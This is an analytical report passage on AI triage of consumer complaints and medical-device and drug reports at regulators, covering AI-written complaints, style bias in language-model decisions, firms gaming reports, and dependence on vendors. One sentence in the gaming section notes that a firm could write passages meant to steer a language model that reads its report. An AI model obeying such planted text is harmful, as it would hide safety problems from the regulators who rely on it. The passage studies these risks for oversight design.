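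### New hurdles at intake

On 4 February 2026, the CFPB added warnings to its complaint form telling people to dispute errors with a credit bureau before complaining to the agency. It has since required people who create an account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and told third parties to disclose their involvement. It also plans to check addresses. The CFPB argues that abuse of the system delays legitimate complaints, and that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already sets out how people should dispute errors. It now counts a complaint in its backlog only after 30 days, so one that waits 29 days for manual review would not appear in that figure.

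Consumer Federation of America's *CFPB Takes Steps to Reduce the Number of People Who Seek Help* (2026) presents several consumer groups' objections. The warnings also appear before complaints about mortgages and other products, and people must agree to statements about their eligibility. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center argues that the law that created the CFPB doesn't require people to contact a credit bureau first. The groups also note that the industry had asked for fewer complaints. According to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*, the credit bureaus' trade association requested a prominent notice, two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number.

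Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt-collection agency, told National Mortgage News that the hurdles would deter legitimate complaints without much reducing frivolous ones. A limit per phone number would hurt families who share a phone, and a limit per internet address would hurt people who complain from libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. Joann Needleman, a lawyer who advises financial companies, answered that duplicates already make the real disputes hard to find.

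Both sides are making predictions, which the Bureau could test by counting how many people open the form and abandon it at each step, by product. The counts would show whether title-loan complaints fall as sharply as credit-reporting ones. A hurdle at intake filters out complaints before they reach the triage system, and it is harder to audit than a cut-off inside that system because an abandoned complaint leaves nothing to read.

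### How many complaints people write with AI

Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 687,241 CFPB complaints in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). Their statistical method estimates the share of a large body of text that AI wrote or substantially changed, without classifying individual complaints. The estimated share rose from 1.5% (the false-positive level) before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024.

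*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) gives a lower figure. Shin, Kim and Shin ran a detection program on 1,134,512 complaints and counted only those with a score of at least 99%. By that measure, AI had probably written 9.8% of complaints in March 2024. The two results are compatible, since a complaint that someone drafted and ChatGPT tidied up might add to the first figure but not the second.

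Both studies end in 2024, and AI use has grown a great deal since, so the current share is probably higher. Outsiders will find it harder to measure because the CFPB has decided to stop publishing complaint narratives (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*).

### Whether AI-written complaints do better

Shin and colleagues compared 244,407 complaints from the 16 months after ChatGPT's release. Companies gave relief in 49.3% of those that AI had probably written and 39.9% of those that people had probably written alone. Because people who use AI may differ in other ways, the researchers chose two measures of each complainant's postal area that they expected to affect AI use but not the company's decision: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home.

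By this method's estimate, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The results also suggested that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use AI. The estimated increase in the odds of relief was about 22% before correcting for this, and about 40% after the correction and with more controls.

The method assumes that the two facts influence relief only through AI use, which is debatable because areas with many non-English speakers may also have different banks or different problems. Shin and colleagues controlled for income, education, the type of complaint and the content of the text, and they found no significant link between the two facts and relief before ChatGPT existed. They also ran three online experiments in which a total of 1,010 participants judged complaints as if they worked for the company. Participants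 were more likely to grant relief when AI had improved the presentation of a complaint without changing its content.

These results describe decisions by companies and by people playing that role, not an oversight body's triage. But a triage model trained on such decisions would probably learn the same preference for polished writing. A ranking also has a fixed number of places above the cut-off, so each report that moves above it pushes another below. Suppose a body reads 200 of 1,000 reports, 180 of the 1,000 were written with AI, and using AI raises the chance that staff read a report by the same 6.9 points. About 12 more reports written with AI would rise above the cut-off and displace 12 others. The chance of being read would fall from 20% to 18.5% for the other 820 reports.

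### How language models respond to style

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tests AI models on deciding complaints, which is closer to triage. Language models rewrote 1,000 CFPB complaints in 36 styles each, meant to sound like people of different ages, places, levels of education and social status. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible outcome, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one.

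Older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better. The largest gap in monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between college-educated and high-school styles in decisions by GPT-4o-mini, which awarded money in 8.6% of cases overall. All three models responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to style.

The average effects are small, but the effect on an individual complaint is less predictable. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to some versions and not others for 14.6% of complaints, and GPT-5-mini did so for 22.9%. Someone who submits several rewordings of a complaint therefore gets several chances at an award, and a duplicate finder may not link them. An AI agent can produce many such rewordings almost for free.

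Some of the rewrites altered a fact. One AI auditor found material changes in 3.3% of a sample and another in 11.7%, but decisions still varied among versions that neither had flagged.

In experiments on other kinds of text, such as product descriptions, language models tended to prefer versions written by language models. Neither Priest nor Shin and colleagues tested this on complaints with an AI as the judge. Language models wrote all of Priest's versions, so the study cannot compare them with human writing, but it does show that the choice of AI writer matters. When Jev picked the most probable outcome, it awarded money to 6.6% of the versions GPT-4o-mini wrote and 7.9% of those GPT-5-mini wrote from the same complaints. That 1.3-point difference is larger than any of the gaps between age, education or status groups. GPT-5-mini may have changed more facts, but the auditors checked only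 GPT-4o-mini's versions.

If staff instead come to associate AI-style prose with spam, a model trained on their decisions will rank it lower. This would affect many people with limited English, since Shin and colleagues found that AI use at first grew fastest in areas with many non-English speakers.

### AI-assisted complaints in the UK and Ireland

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between customers and financial firms, and each side can reply to a case handler's initial view. In evidence to an FCA review, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small early sample that AI had contributed to up to 35% of these replies. The figure covers people already in a dispute, so it isn't comparable with the American shares.

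The service finds that AI can help people organise a complaint or overcome a language barrier. But it has received long, incoherent submissions that cite laws and earlier decisions that do not exist. Some professional representatives, who may take up to 30% of any award, have answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing several errors. Checking this material takes staff time away from other cases. Heavy users of AI also tend to take firmer positions and ask more often for a final decision by an ombudsman.

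Other public bodies describe similar problems. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that the Irish commission has seen a surge in complaints compiled with AI and advises people to "submit something short and to the point". TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* (November 2026) describes UK councils and other authorities receiving more and longer complaints without any extra budget.

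Longer complaints could skew a triage model's results even if staff never read them. Lareb's model for drug reports relied partly on text length, which reveals very little when anyone can produce ten pages in a minute. A model for data-protection complaints with a similar feature might rank someone who followed the Irish advice below someone who ignored it.

### Who sent the report

Oversight bodies often record who sent a report, and a model can use that information directly or infer it from the text. Suppose a cardiologist and a patient both report an irregular heartbeat after a new tablet. The cardiologist gives the dose, the time of onset and the ECG result, while the patient writes "my heart went funny on the new pills". Uppsala Monitoring Centre's vigiRank, which gives extra weight to nearly complete reports, would probably favour the cardiologist's report.

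There are good reasons to rank doctors' reports above patients', since a doctor can rule out other causes. But patients may notice effects they never mention to a doctor, such as a loss of interest in sex. An agency could compare the average ranks of doctors' and patients' reports about the same reaction to see how much higher the model ranks doctors' reports. It could then read some of the patients' reports that the model ranked low.

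In consumer finance, the outcome of a complaint can be linked more closely to the company than to the problem reported. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, used 176,942 CFPB complaints about checking and savings accounts to build a model that predicts which complaints end in a payment. The company's name was by far the field most closely linked to the company's response, scoring 0.51 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), compared with 0.12 for the detailed type of problem. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One paid in under 15%, and under 5% in later years.

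Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such a model as an early warning. But if staff read complaints in order of predicted payment, those from Capital One's customers would tend to come last because the bank seldom pays. Banks may differ in how often they pay partly because they receive different kinds of complaint and partly because some refuse valid claims. A regulator would want to see complaints about those refusals first.

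### Reducing the advantage of polish

Shin and colleagues call AI an "equalizer" because it seems to help people who would otherwise have done worse. Liang and colleagues' figures partly support this. In mid-2024, AI's share of complaint text was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. But it was 18.2% in the most urbanised areas and only 10.9% elsewhere.

An oversight body could also standardize the style of complaints. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in one plain, neutral style before deciding it. The gap between education levels fell by 94% and the gap between status levels by 87%, and the model remained about as sensitive to the facts as before. For Jev, however, the same rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so that the younger and less educated styles did better. It also did not make decisions on individual complaints measurably more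 consistent. A body that adopts this method would need to test it with its own model.

A stricter method would have a language model extract the facts, such as the amount, the dates and whether the bank had replied, and calculate the priority score from those alone. Priest did not test this, but the models responded much more strongly to facts than to style, which suggests it could work. It would not help people who leave out the facts. All of Priest's versions were meant to contain the same facts, but the customer who wrote "they took $40 off me twice" gave no dates and did not name the fee. A chatbot could ask for any missing facts at intake.

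Forms with fixed fields can also leave out important information. The Financial Ombudsman Service warns that rigid algorithms in financial firms' own triage may filter out complex or unusual vulnerabilities. For example, a form with fields only for the amount and the date would probably omit a customer's passing mention that her husband used to handle the money and died in March.

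## Gaming by supervised firms

A supervised firm often wants reports about it to go unread, since a report can lead to an inspection, a recall or a lawsuit. In some fields, the firm has to write the report itself. For example, manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

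Gaming means deliberately changing what a firm reports, or how, to get a more convenient result from the triage system. A clerk who picks the wrong category by mistake isn't gaming. Firms also have lawful discretion. For example, the FDA lets the makers of many devices report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries, and a company that does so isn't gaming, even if its malfunctions become harder to notice. The database record can look the same in all these cases.

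### What a firm can change

Suppose 40 infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein, stop without warning, and two patients die. The manufacturer makes several choices before the FDA sees anything, and each would change an input to a triage model. The last row applies to consumer complaints, which firms close themselves.

| The firm decides | What changes for the triage model |
|---|---|
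| Whether to report an event | Whether there is a report to score, and the count for the product |
| When to report it | The dates, and the size of any sudden rise |
| Which category to choose | The severity field and the problem code |
| Which words to use | The text, its length and its resemblance to reports that mattered before |
| Whether to send one report per event or one for many | The number of reports and of separate narratives |
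| How to record a complaint as closed | The label that the model learns from |

If the company files the two deaths as malfunctions, the severity field does not show them. If it writes "device did not operate as intended" instead of "the pump stopped and the patient died", the text contains nothing alarming. A firm could also write passages to steer a language model that reads the report. If the company sends all 40 events as one summary, they may count as one report, and a rule that needs at least three, like the European one for drugs, would not flag the pump.

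A firm could also hide a rise in reports by spreading them over several months. If the FDA normally receives 100 reports a month about this type of pump, the count typically varies by about ten by chance. Forty extra reports in one month would stand out, but ten extra in each of four months would not.

The evidence that firms do these things comes mostly from studies of reporting rules and human triage in FDA device reporting. These studies show that firms have a motive and the means to influence which reports get attention, but not that any firm has gamed an AI model. Firms may be able to extend these practices to AI easily, however, because drug manufacturers write the field alert reports that an FDA model already rates for risk.

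### Bulk reports

For decades the FDA allowed some device makers to send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. More than a million reports from about 15 years were kept in a database that only the FDA could open. An FDA spokeswoman said the arrangement let the agency review reports more efficiently without losing quality.

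The FDA ended that programme in 2019. The quarterly malfunction summaries are a separate scheme, which began in 2018. According to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory staff, the agency receives more than two million device reports a year, mostly about malfunctions, and expects summaries to reduce paperwork and make safety problems easier to see. That expectation is reasonable, because one report that a button cracked on 500 devices is more informative than 500 separate reports, provided that it gives the number.

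Many summary reports lack basic information. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in *The BMJ* which found that device makers have relied more on summary reporting since 2019, because the FDA continued to allow it through exemptions that it never published. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described an adverse event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11%, it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

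The summaries are much vaguer than other reports, though some vagueness is normal because a patient can react badly to a device that works as designed. openFDA (2026), the agency's public data service, lists how often each problem code appeared in device reports between mid-May and early September 2026. The code for an adverse event without an identified problem appeared 67,215 times, which is below 6% of the more than 1.1 million appearances of the most common codes. The comparison is rough, because a report can carry several codes, the summaries may cover different devices and openFDA does not validate its counts, but the summaries' share of 57% is nearly ten times as high.

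Triage models usually rank a report lower when information is missing, and both vigiRank and InfoViP favour complete drug reports. If the FDA sorted device reports the same way, a manufacturer could push a report down the queue by choosing "insufficient information". The manufacturer would not have to write anything false, and the agency would struggle to prove that the manufacturer knew more.

The bundling was lawful because the FDA had allowed it. The wrong event counts were at least errors, and the figures don't show whether anyone made them on purpose. A model should not treat each report as one event, and should take the number of events from the narrative or attached data where it can.

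### Late reports

Device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises an earlier *BMJ* study, which compared the date manufacturers learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. The study covered 4,432,548 manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022, involving 88,448 devices made by 3,028 manufacturers.

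| Type of report | Reports | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

The summary opens with a larger figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but this includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. The 600,497 reports were late according to their dates, and two-thirds of them arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

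Reports of deaths were late least often, whereas they would have been late most often if firms mainly held back their worst news. However, among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices. The researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, but that concentration can be misleading. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), a Becton Dickinson spokesperson said that the company's late reports came from a review of two million service records, dating back to 2018, after an inspection in March 2020. On this account, the company found events it had missed and reported them. A regulator that punished every late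 report equally would discourage other firms from doing similar reviews.

Such a batch would also distort a triage model's results. If the model uses the date the agency received each report, two-year-old failures look like a sudden surge. If it uses the date of the event, the failures may seem no longer current. The model needs both dates, and a firm that leaves one out should not benefit. At present, a manufacturer cannot be shown to have missed the deadline if its report has no valid date, which protects careless and dishonest firms alike.

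The most urgent reports are the hardest for outsiders to check. Manufacturers have only five working days to report when a serious danger to the public calls for action, but MedTech Dive, a trade news site, points out that the database doesn't mark which reports fall under that rule.

### Deaths in other categories

The category a manufacturer chooses for an incident report can decide whether anyone reads it. The FDA manually reviews every report filed as a death but does not have the staff to review most others, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*. MassDevice's *Abbott, Edwards may have mislabeled hundreds of patient deaths* reports that FDA analysts read reports in the order of the manufacturer's category, starting with deaths.

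*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021) measured how many deaths reporters had filed in the wrong category. The researchers searched reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for terms such as "patient died" and "patient expired", and found 290,141 that appeared to describe a death or serious injury. Reporters had filed 151,145 of these as deaths and about 139,000 as something else. The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 from the second group and found that the patient had died in 23% of them (95% confidence interval 20% to 25%).

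Applied to the whole group, that is about 31,552 deaths. Another 151,145 were filed correctly, so about 17% of the deaths were in categories that the FDA does not routinely review in full.

The FDA replied that a report containing the word "death" is not always a death report, and that many of the disputed reports concerned high-risk devices, whose users are often very ill. This is a fair point, because the rule requires a death report only if the device may have caused or contributed to the death, or if the cause is unknown. If a man with a pacemaker dies of cancer, his death need not be in the death category, though the study would count it among the 31,552. The study also missed any death that the narrative did not mention, so the true number of wrongly filed deaths could be higher or lower.

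AI could help here, because a model that reads the narrative can rank "patient expired" near the top whichever box the manufacturer ticked. Word searches do this crudely, since 77% of the sampled reports turned out not to involve a death, but current language models can tell "the patient died" from "the battery died". However, firms would then have more reason to word the narrative carefully. Currently, a manufacturer can file a death as an injury and still describe it honestly in the text, because the text has little influence on who reads the report.

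### Telling gaming from error

Intent is hard to observe, but the pattern of a firm's mistakes can give some evidence of it. Honest mistakes should go in both directions, while gaming should favour the firm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found mistakes that did not favour the company. Only two of the reports it studied on AI-based devices were filed as deaths. Both concerned the same blood glucose monitor, and both narratives stated that the death was unrelated to the device. A firm trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to file such reports as deaths.

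Another check is to compare two reports of the same event. Some health facilities must also report device problems to the FDA. If hospitals report a pump's failures as injuries while its manufacturer reports the same failures as malfunctions, and this happens much more often than with other pumps, the agency has reason to ask questions. Duplicate reports make events harder to count, but they are useful for this check.

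A change in the triage rules gives an agency a third opportunity to detect gaming. Suppose the agency announces that staff will read every report with a severity of four or five. If one firm starts rating incidents as threes the next month that it would previously have rated as fours, while hospitals' ratings of its products stay the same, gaming is the most likely explanation. The agency can run this check only if it keeps dated records of its rules and of the ratings firms submitted under each one.

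### When firms write the labels

Firms that receive complaints can influence a triage model even more directly, through the labels it learns from. Researchers need to label which complaints are justified, and the easiest way to do this in CFPB data is to use the company's response. *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) labels a complaint "meritorious" if the company closed it with any kind of relief, and "non-meritorious" otherwise.

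Relief can indicate that a firm broke the rules, because companies sometimes grant it to avoid trouble with regulators or the courts. But a bank may also refund $30 because that is cheaper than arguing, or refuse a valid claim because few customers persist. Gao and colleagues recognise that companies are sometimes reluctant to grant relief. They aim to help financial institutions decide which complaints deserve relief and keep the percentage that receive it under control, and they count it as an advantage of one version of their method that it classes fewer complaints as meritorious. A regulator that used the same labels would adopt the bank's view of which complaints have merit.

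They used 2,849 complaints about Bank of America's credit and prepaid cards, of which 1,051 had led to relief. The two most accurate of their five methods were right about 67% of the time but identified only 13% and 15% of the complaints that had led to relief. Labelling every complaint "non-meritorious" would have been right 63% of the time. The wording of a complaint is evidently a poor guide to whether the bank will pay, as one would expect if the decision depends largely on the bank.

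Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 complaints about wrongly charged overdraft fees, and 400 of each thousand are justified. Bank A grants relief in 360 cases and Bank B in 40. A model trained on these outcomes, with the company's name as an input, estimates that such a complaint has a 36% chance of merit at Bank A and 4% at Bank B, so staff read Bank A's complaints first. Bank B gets less scrutiny because it refused 360 valid claims. If regulators then ask it fewer questions, it has little reason to change, and the next round of training data will contain the same refusals.

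Removing the bank's name from the model's inputs helps only partly. If the text doesn't reveal the bank, complaints about both banks would then score 20%, half the true rate of 40%. Scores for Bank B's customers would rise, but scores for Bank A's would fall because of Bank B's refusals. Staff could produce a better label by reading a sample of complaints from each firm, including those the firm rejected, and judging them without seeing the outcome.

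A firm's record of an outcome can also differ from what it did. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026), the CFPB announced on 24 June 2026 that credit bureaus had not reported their responses to complaints uniformly. The CFPB issued a new company manual that standardises the closure categories. Before that, one credit bureau could record a corrected entry as non-monetary relief while another recorded the same correction as an explanation. A model trained on those records would rate complaints against the first company as more likely to have merit.

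The Bureau described this as a flaw in the system and did not accuse anyone of gaming. The flaw weakens the consumer groups' argument from the rise in relief at the three big credit bureaus, since part of that rise could reflect labelling. It also means data from before and after the manual are not comparable. A model trained on old closures will have learned each company's labelling habits, and a jump in relief late in 2026 may only show that companies followed the new instructions.

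The CFPB is also considering new response categories, including one for users who appear to be abusing the complaint process. The surge in complaints gives it good reason to want one. But if companies choose the category, they will be labelling the people who complain about them, and a triage model trained on those labels would learn to rank similar complaints low. Such labels can be very uneven, since most of the reports of suspected fraud came from one credit bureau.

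### Too many reports

A firm can also hide a harm by reporting a great deal. The economist Előd Takáts analysed excessive reporting in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a study of banks that must report suspected money laundering. Governments fine banks for failing to report it, but not for reporting too much. If the fines are very high, banks report transactions they barely suspect, and the reports lose their value as information.

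The logic fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability that an event is a real harm, *c* the cost of reporting it, and *F* the fine the firm expects if it fails to report a real harm (the amount multiplied by the chance of being caught). The firm reports when

pF > c, or p > c/F.

A higher fine (F) lowers the threshold c/F, where c is the cost of reporting an event, so the firm also reports events that are less likely to be real harms. Suppose a firm has 1,000 events, of which 20 have a 50% chance of being real harms, 180 have a 5% chance and 800 have a 0.25% chance. Reporting costs $100 per event, and the oversight body can read 50 reports.

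| Expected fine | Threshold | Reports sent | Real harms among them | Real harms found if staff read up to 50 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 2% | 200 | 19 | about 5 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 21 | about 1 |

With the highest fine, firms report every real harm, but staff find almost none of them. In the first row, the firm did the triage itself by deciding what to report. In the last row, staff can no longer take a report as a sign that the firm was worried.

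AI triage could restore it, but only if the reports contain what the firm knows. If a model ranked all 1,000 reports as well as the firm could, it would put the 20 strongest cases first and some of the 180 next. Staff would then find 11 or 12 real harms by reading 50 reports, slightly more than in the first row. The firm has service records, returned devices and engineers' opinions, but if it sends the same three bland sentences about every event, the model has no basis for ranking the reports.

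Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report, which would raise *c*. Both would reduce weak reports, but they would also weaken the incentive to report a real harm. Device reporting may have the opposite problem from banking. Madris Kinard, who co-wrote the study of misfiled deaths, told ICIJ that manufacturers face no fines. Kinard runs a company that sells software for searching device reports, and so has an interest in the subject. If the statement is right, *F* is close to zero and the model predicts too few reports.

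AI may push the balance towards too many reports. If a language model can draft a report for $10 instead of $100, the reporting threshold at an unchanged expected fine of $5,000 falls from 2% to 0.2%. The firm in the example then sends all 1,000 reports, even if it has no bad intentions.

A firm could also weaken disproportionality analysis by deliberately flooding the database with reports. Suppose a drug has 200 reports, ten of them of liver failure, in a large database where liver failure appears in one report in 1,000. The reporting odds ratio is about 53, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 28, above the alarm level of 1. If the firm adds 5,800 reports of headaches and mild nausea, the ratio falls to 1.7 and the lower end to 0.9, so the drug no longer triggers an alarm. The extra reports may all be true. The studies above contain no evidence that a firm has done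 this, and an analyst could undo the effect by counting only serious reactions.

### Should the criteria be secret?

Publishing triage criteria helps firms adapt their reports to them. The FDA has made public that it reads every report filed as a death, so any manufacturer can work out that filing a death as an injury makes a review less likely. A published list of the words and fields that raise a priority score would give firms many more ways to lower a report's score, and they could use language models to rewrite the report until it scored below the cut-off.

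Keeping triage criteria secret protects less than it seems to, because large firms can learn the criteria from experience. A manufacturer that sends 5,000 reports in each of two categories and receives follow-up questions about 250 in one and 100 in the other knows which category to prefer. A firm with 20 reports in each would receive perhaps one question, too few to learn anything from. Patients and researchers receive no follow-up questions, so secrecy hides the criteria from them while the largest firms gradually learn them.

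Public information also let outsiders discover most of the problems in device reporting. Researchers could find the late reports and misfiled deaths because the database and the filing rules were public. They could not examine the million reports in the FDA's closed database or the unpublished exemptions that allowed bulk reporting after 2019. Hidden scoring criteria create the same obstacle, since nobody can check whether a body follows a rule without knowing the rule. The CFPB's decision to stop publishing complaint narratives will make it harder for outsiders to check whether companies label their closures fairly.

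Ribas and Bermudez (2022), in *Risk-based regulation for all*, argue for methods that regulators can explain in public. Ribas works for Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator. They note that the public often cannot see how regulators choose whom to monitor and that courts cannot review it, which makes such decisions more vulnerable to improper influence. Their own method uses simple arithmetic to decide which towns inspectors should visit. For each town, it divides the complaint rate *x* by the rate *y* that one would expect from connected towns:

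d = x / y.

If the regulator expects 10 complaints per million customers in a town and receives 20, the town scores 2 and inspectors go there first. If an operator's service is terrible everywhere, with 100 complaints per million in every town, each town scores 1. Ribas and Bermudez intended this, because the method is for finding local problems, but anyone can see this gap from the formula, and a consumer group can ask what Anatel does about national problems. The operator can read the formula too, but gains little from doing so, because it would have to stop its customers complaining to lower the score.

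The risk of publishing criteria therefore depends on who controls the inputs. Criteria based on customers' complaints or hospital reports are fairly safe to publish. Where the firm writes the report, an oversight body could publish the kinds of harm it prioritises, the information it uses and its error rates, but show the exact weights and cut-off only to independent auditors bound to confidentiality. The body can find out how easily wording affects its scores by planting test reports, a method covered in a later section.

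The oversight body can also have staff read a random share *q* of the low-ranked reports, so that no wording guarantees a report goes unread. Suppose a firm saves *g* by misfiling an event and pays a penalty *F* if someone notices. Misfiling then pays only if g > qF. With a saving of $10,000 and a penalty of $500,000, reading just over 2% of the low-ranked reports removes the incentive. The body can announce the percentage, because firms still can't tell which reports staff will pick. A penalty that large might push firms to file doubtful cases as deaths, which is the crying-wolf problem again, so the body would have to watch for that too.

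Reading a random sample of reports can catch a death that a firm described under the wrong heading. If the firm left the death out of the narrative, the oversight body needs to hear about it from someone else, such as the hospital or the family.

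## Dependence on vendors

Supervised firms can change what goes into a triage system, but the vendor can change how the system ranks every report, often without meaning any harm. An oversight body depends on its vendor to the extent that it cannot run, inspect, change or replace the system without the vendor's help.

### What happens when the answer is no

Many suppliers run their models on their own servers and sell access to them, so they can update them without asking their customers. Suppose a financial ombudsman receives 1,000 complaints a month, 50 of which deserve attention, and staff read the 200 that the model ranks highest. Six of the 50 are about funeral plans. The supplier then installs a new version of the model.

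| Complaints that deserve attention | Received | Read before the update | Read after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral plans | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 44 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 40 |

Staff still read 200 complaints and find 40 that matter, so precision stays at 20% and nobody has a reason to look for a problem. If the cut-off had been a fixed score, the number of complaints above it would probably have changed, and someone might have asked why.

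An oversight body that relies on a vendor to run its model can suddenly lose access to it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the AI company Anthropic. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users. Fable 5 returned on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected organisations in the United States.

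Inspection matters because it is hard to tell from a score alone what caused it. In the CIOMS example, specialists could see which words affected a prediction, and so learned that familiar brand names were lowering scores. A customer who receives only the score could still change the brand name in a few thousand reports and see whether the scores change, though a contract may limit such testing or forbid publishing the results.

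If only the supplier can change the system, a regulator that discovers a new kind of harm must wait for the supplier to add a category, and may have to pay for it. Until then, complaints about a faulty bank assistant, for example, would keep going into the old categories. The model's knowledge can also go out of date. In June 2025, an FDA official told RAPS (2025) that Elsa, the agency's general AI assistant for staff, had public data only up to April 2024. Officials said it still named Robert Califf as commissioner after he had left the post. A triage model with the same gap might not recognise a medicine launched since then.

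Changing suppliers gets harder with time. In June 2026, the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to keep the contractor Acumen, without inviting competitors, on its programme for monitoring vaccines and other biological products. The contract is worth about $38.4 million over up to three years. Acumen had won the earlier contract competitively, but the FDA argued that the company's systems and staff were now "deeply embedded in ongoing projects" and that switching would duplicate costs and cause delays. This programme analyses health records rather than sorting reports, but triage software could become embedded in the same way.

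If a vendor's triage tool becomes unavailable, staff who haven't sorted reports by hand for five years may do it slowly and inconsistently, and recent recruits will never have learned how. How quickly this skill fades is an open question. Old scores may also be impossible to reproduce. If a coroner asks in 2029 why nobody read a report from 2026, the oversight body needs the version of the model that scored it, the instructions the model received and the report as it stood then. If the vendor has retired the model, the body may have only the stored score.

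### The FDA's new reporting system

The FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on 11 March 2026, according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals*. AEMS is meant to replace seven databases, including MAUDE, which supplied the data for the studies of late and misfiled device reports. In its launch statement, the FDA said it receives about 6 million reports a year and that the old databases cost about $37 million a year. It expects to save about $120 million over five years, and it now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. AEMS also takes consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

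The FDA has published less about the AI in AEMS than its suppliers have. The launch statement quotes the agency's chief AI officer but describes no AI function. An FDA (2025) notice to potential contractors mentions "AI/ML-driven document conversion" with software from the company ThinkTrends. Morgan Lewis quotes a description of AEMS that includes AI tools for redaction and digitisation. In a press release, ThinkTrends claims a larger role for its software. RxLogix (2025), another supplier, describes automated safety alerts it introduced with the FDA before the launch.

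| Task | FDA's launch statement and 2025 notice | Suppliers' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Reading emails, scans and handwriting | AI converts documents | AI extracts and standardises the data |
| Classifying and coding reports | No mention of AI | AI classifies and codes reports |
| Safety alerts | No mention of AI | Thousands of alerts, run weekly across more than 30,000 products |
| Ranking individual reports | No mention | No mention |

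None of these documents explains whether AEMS gives reports a priority score, whether there is a cut-off, or whether InfoViP, the FDA's older tool for sorting drug reports, feeds into it. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* also says it is unclear how the FDA will assess the credibility of reports it publishes in real time.

Even if AEMS does not rank reports, a wrongly coded report is left out of the counts used to raise alarms. ThinkTrends gives no error rate for its coding.

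The FDA chose the main software before it chose a contractor. According to its 2025 notice, the agency would build AEMS around ArisGlobal's LifeSphere MultiVigilance, which already handled drug reports, and contractors must be able to set it up along with software from RxLogix and ThinkTrends. In December 2025, Chickasaw Aerospace won a contract to modernise AEMS, worth up to $9.2 million over 18 months. HigherGov (2025), a site that compiles public contract records, lists one bid and no competition, which US law allows under a programme for small disadvantaged businesses. According to the site, Chickasaw was due to leave the programme in August 2026, which may limit its ability to compete for a follow-up contract.

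A separate award to MPZA for managing the drug-report data is worth up to $5.5 million for one year, according to HigherGov. ThinkTrends received $161,530 for software support, according to the FDA's *ThinkTrends Software Support* (2025). For animal medicines, the FDA (2026) planned to buy from ENNOV without competition because it considers ENNOV the only vendor with suitable software. AEMS therefore depends on at least six companies. The old databases also relied on contractors, but an error in ThinkTrends' software could now affect reports about medicines, food and devices at once.

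The savings are hard to check because the FDA has not explained its calculation in detail. Five years of the old databases would cost $185 million, so a saving of $120 million implies that AEMS will cost about $13 million a year. The Chickasaw and MPZA contracts could together cost up to $11.6 million a year, before any software licences. Some of the contracted work may be temporary or fall outside the FDA's calculation.

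HigherGov's record of the Chickasaw contract lists the price, dates and number of bids, but doesn't show whether the FDA can audit the AI, freeze the version in use or move the agency's data elsewhere. The FDA may well have secured these rights.

### An emergency purchase in the UK

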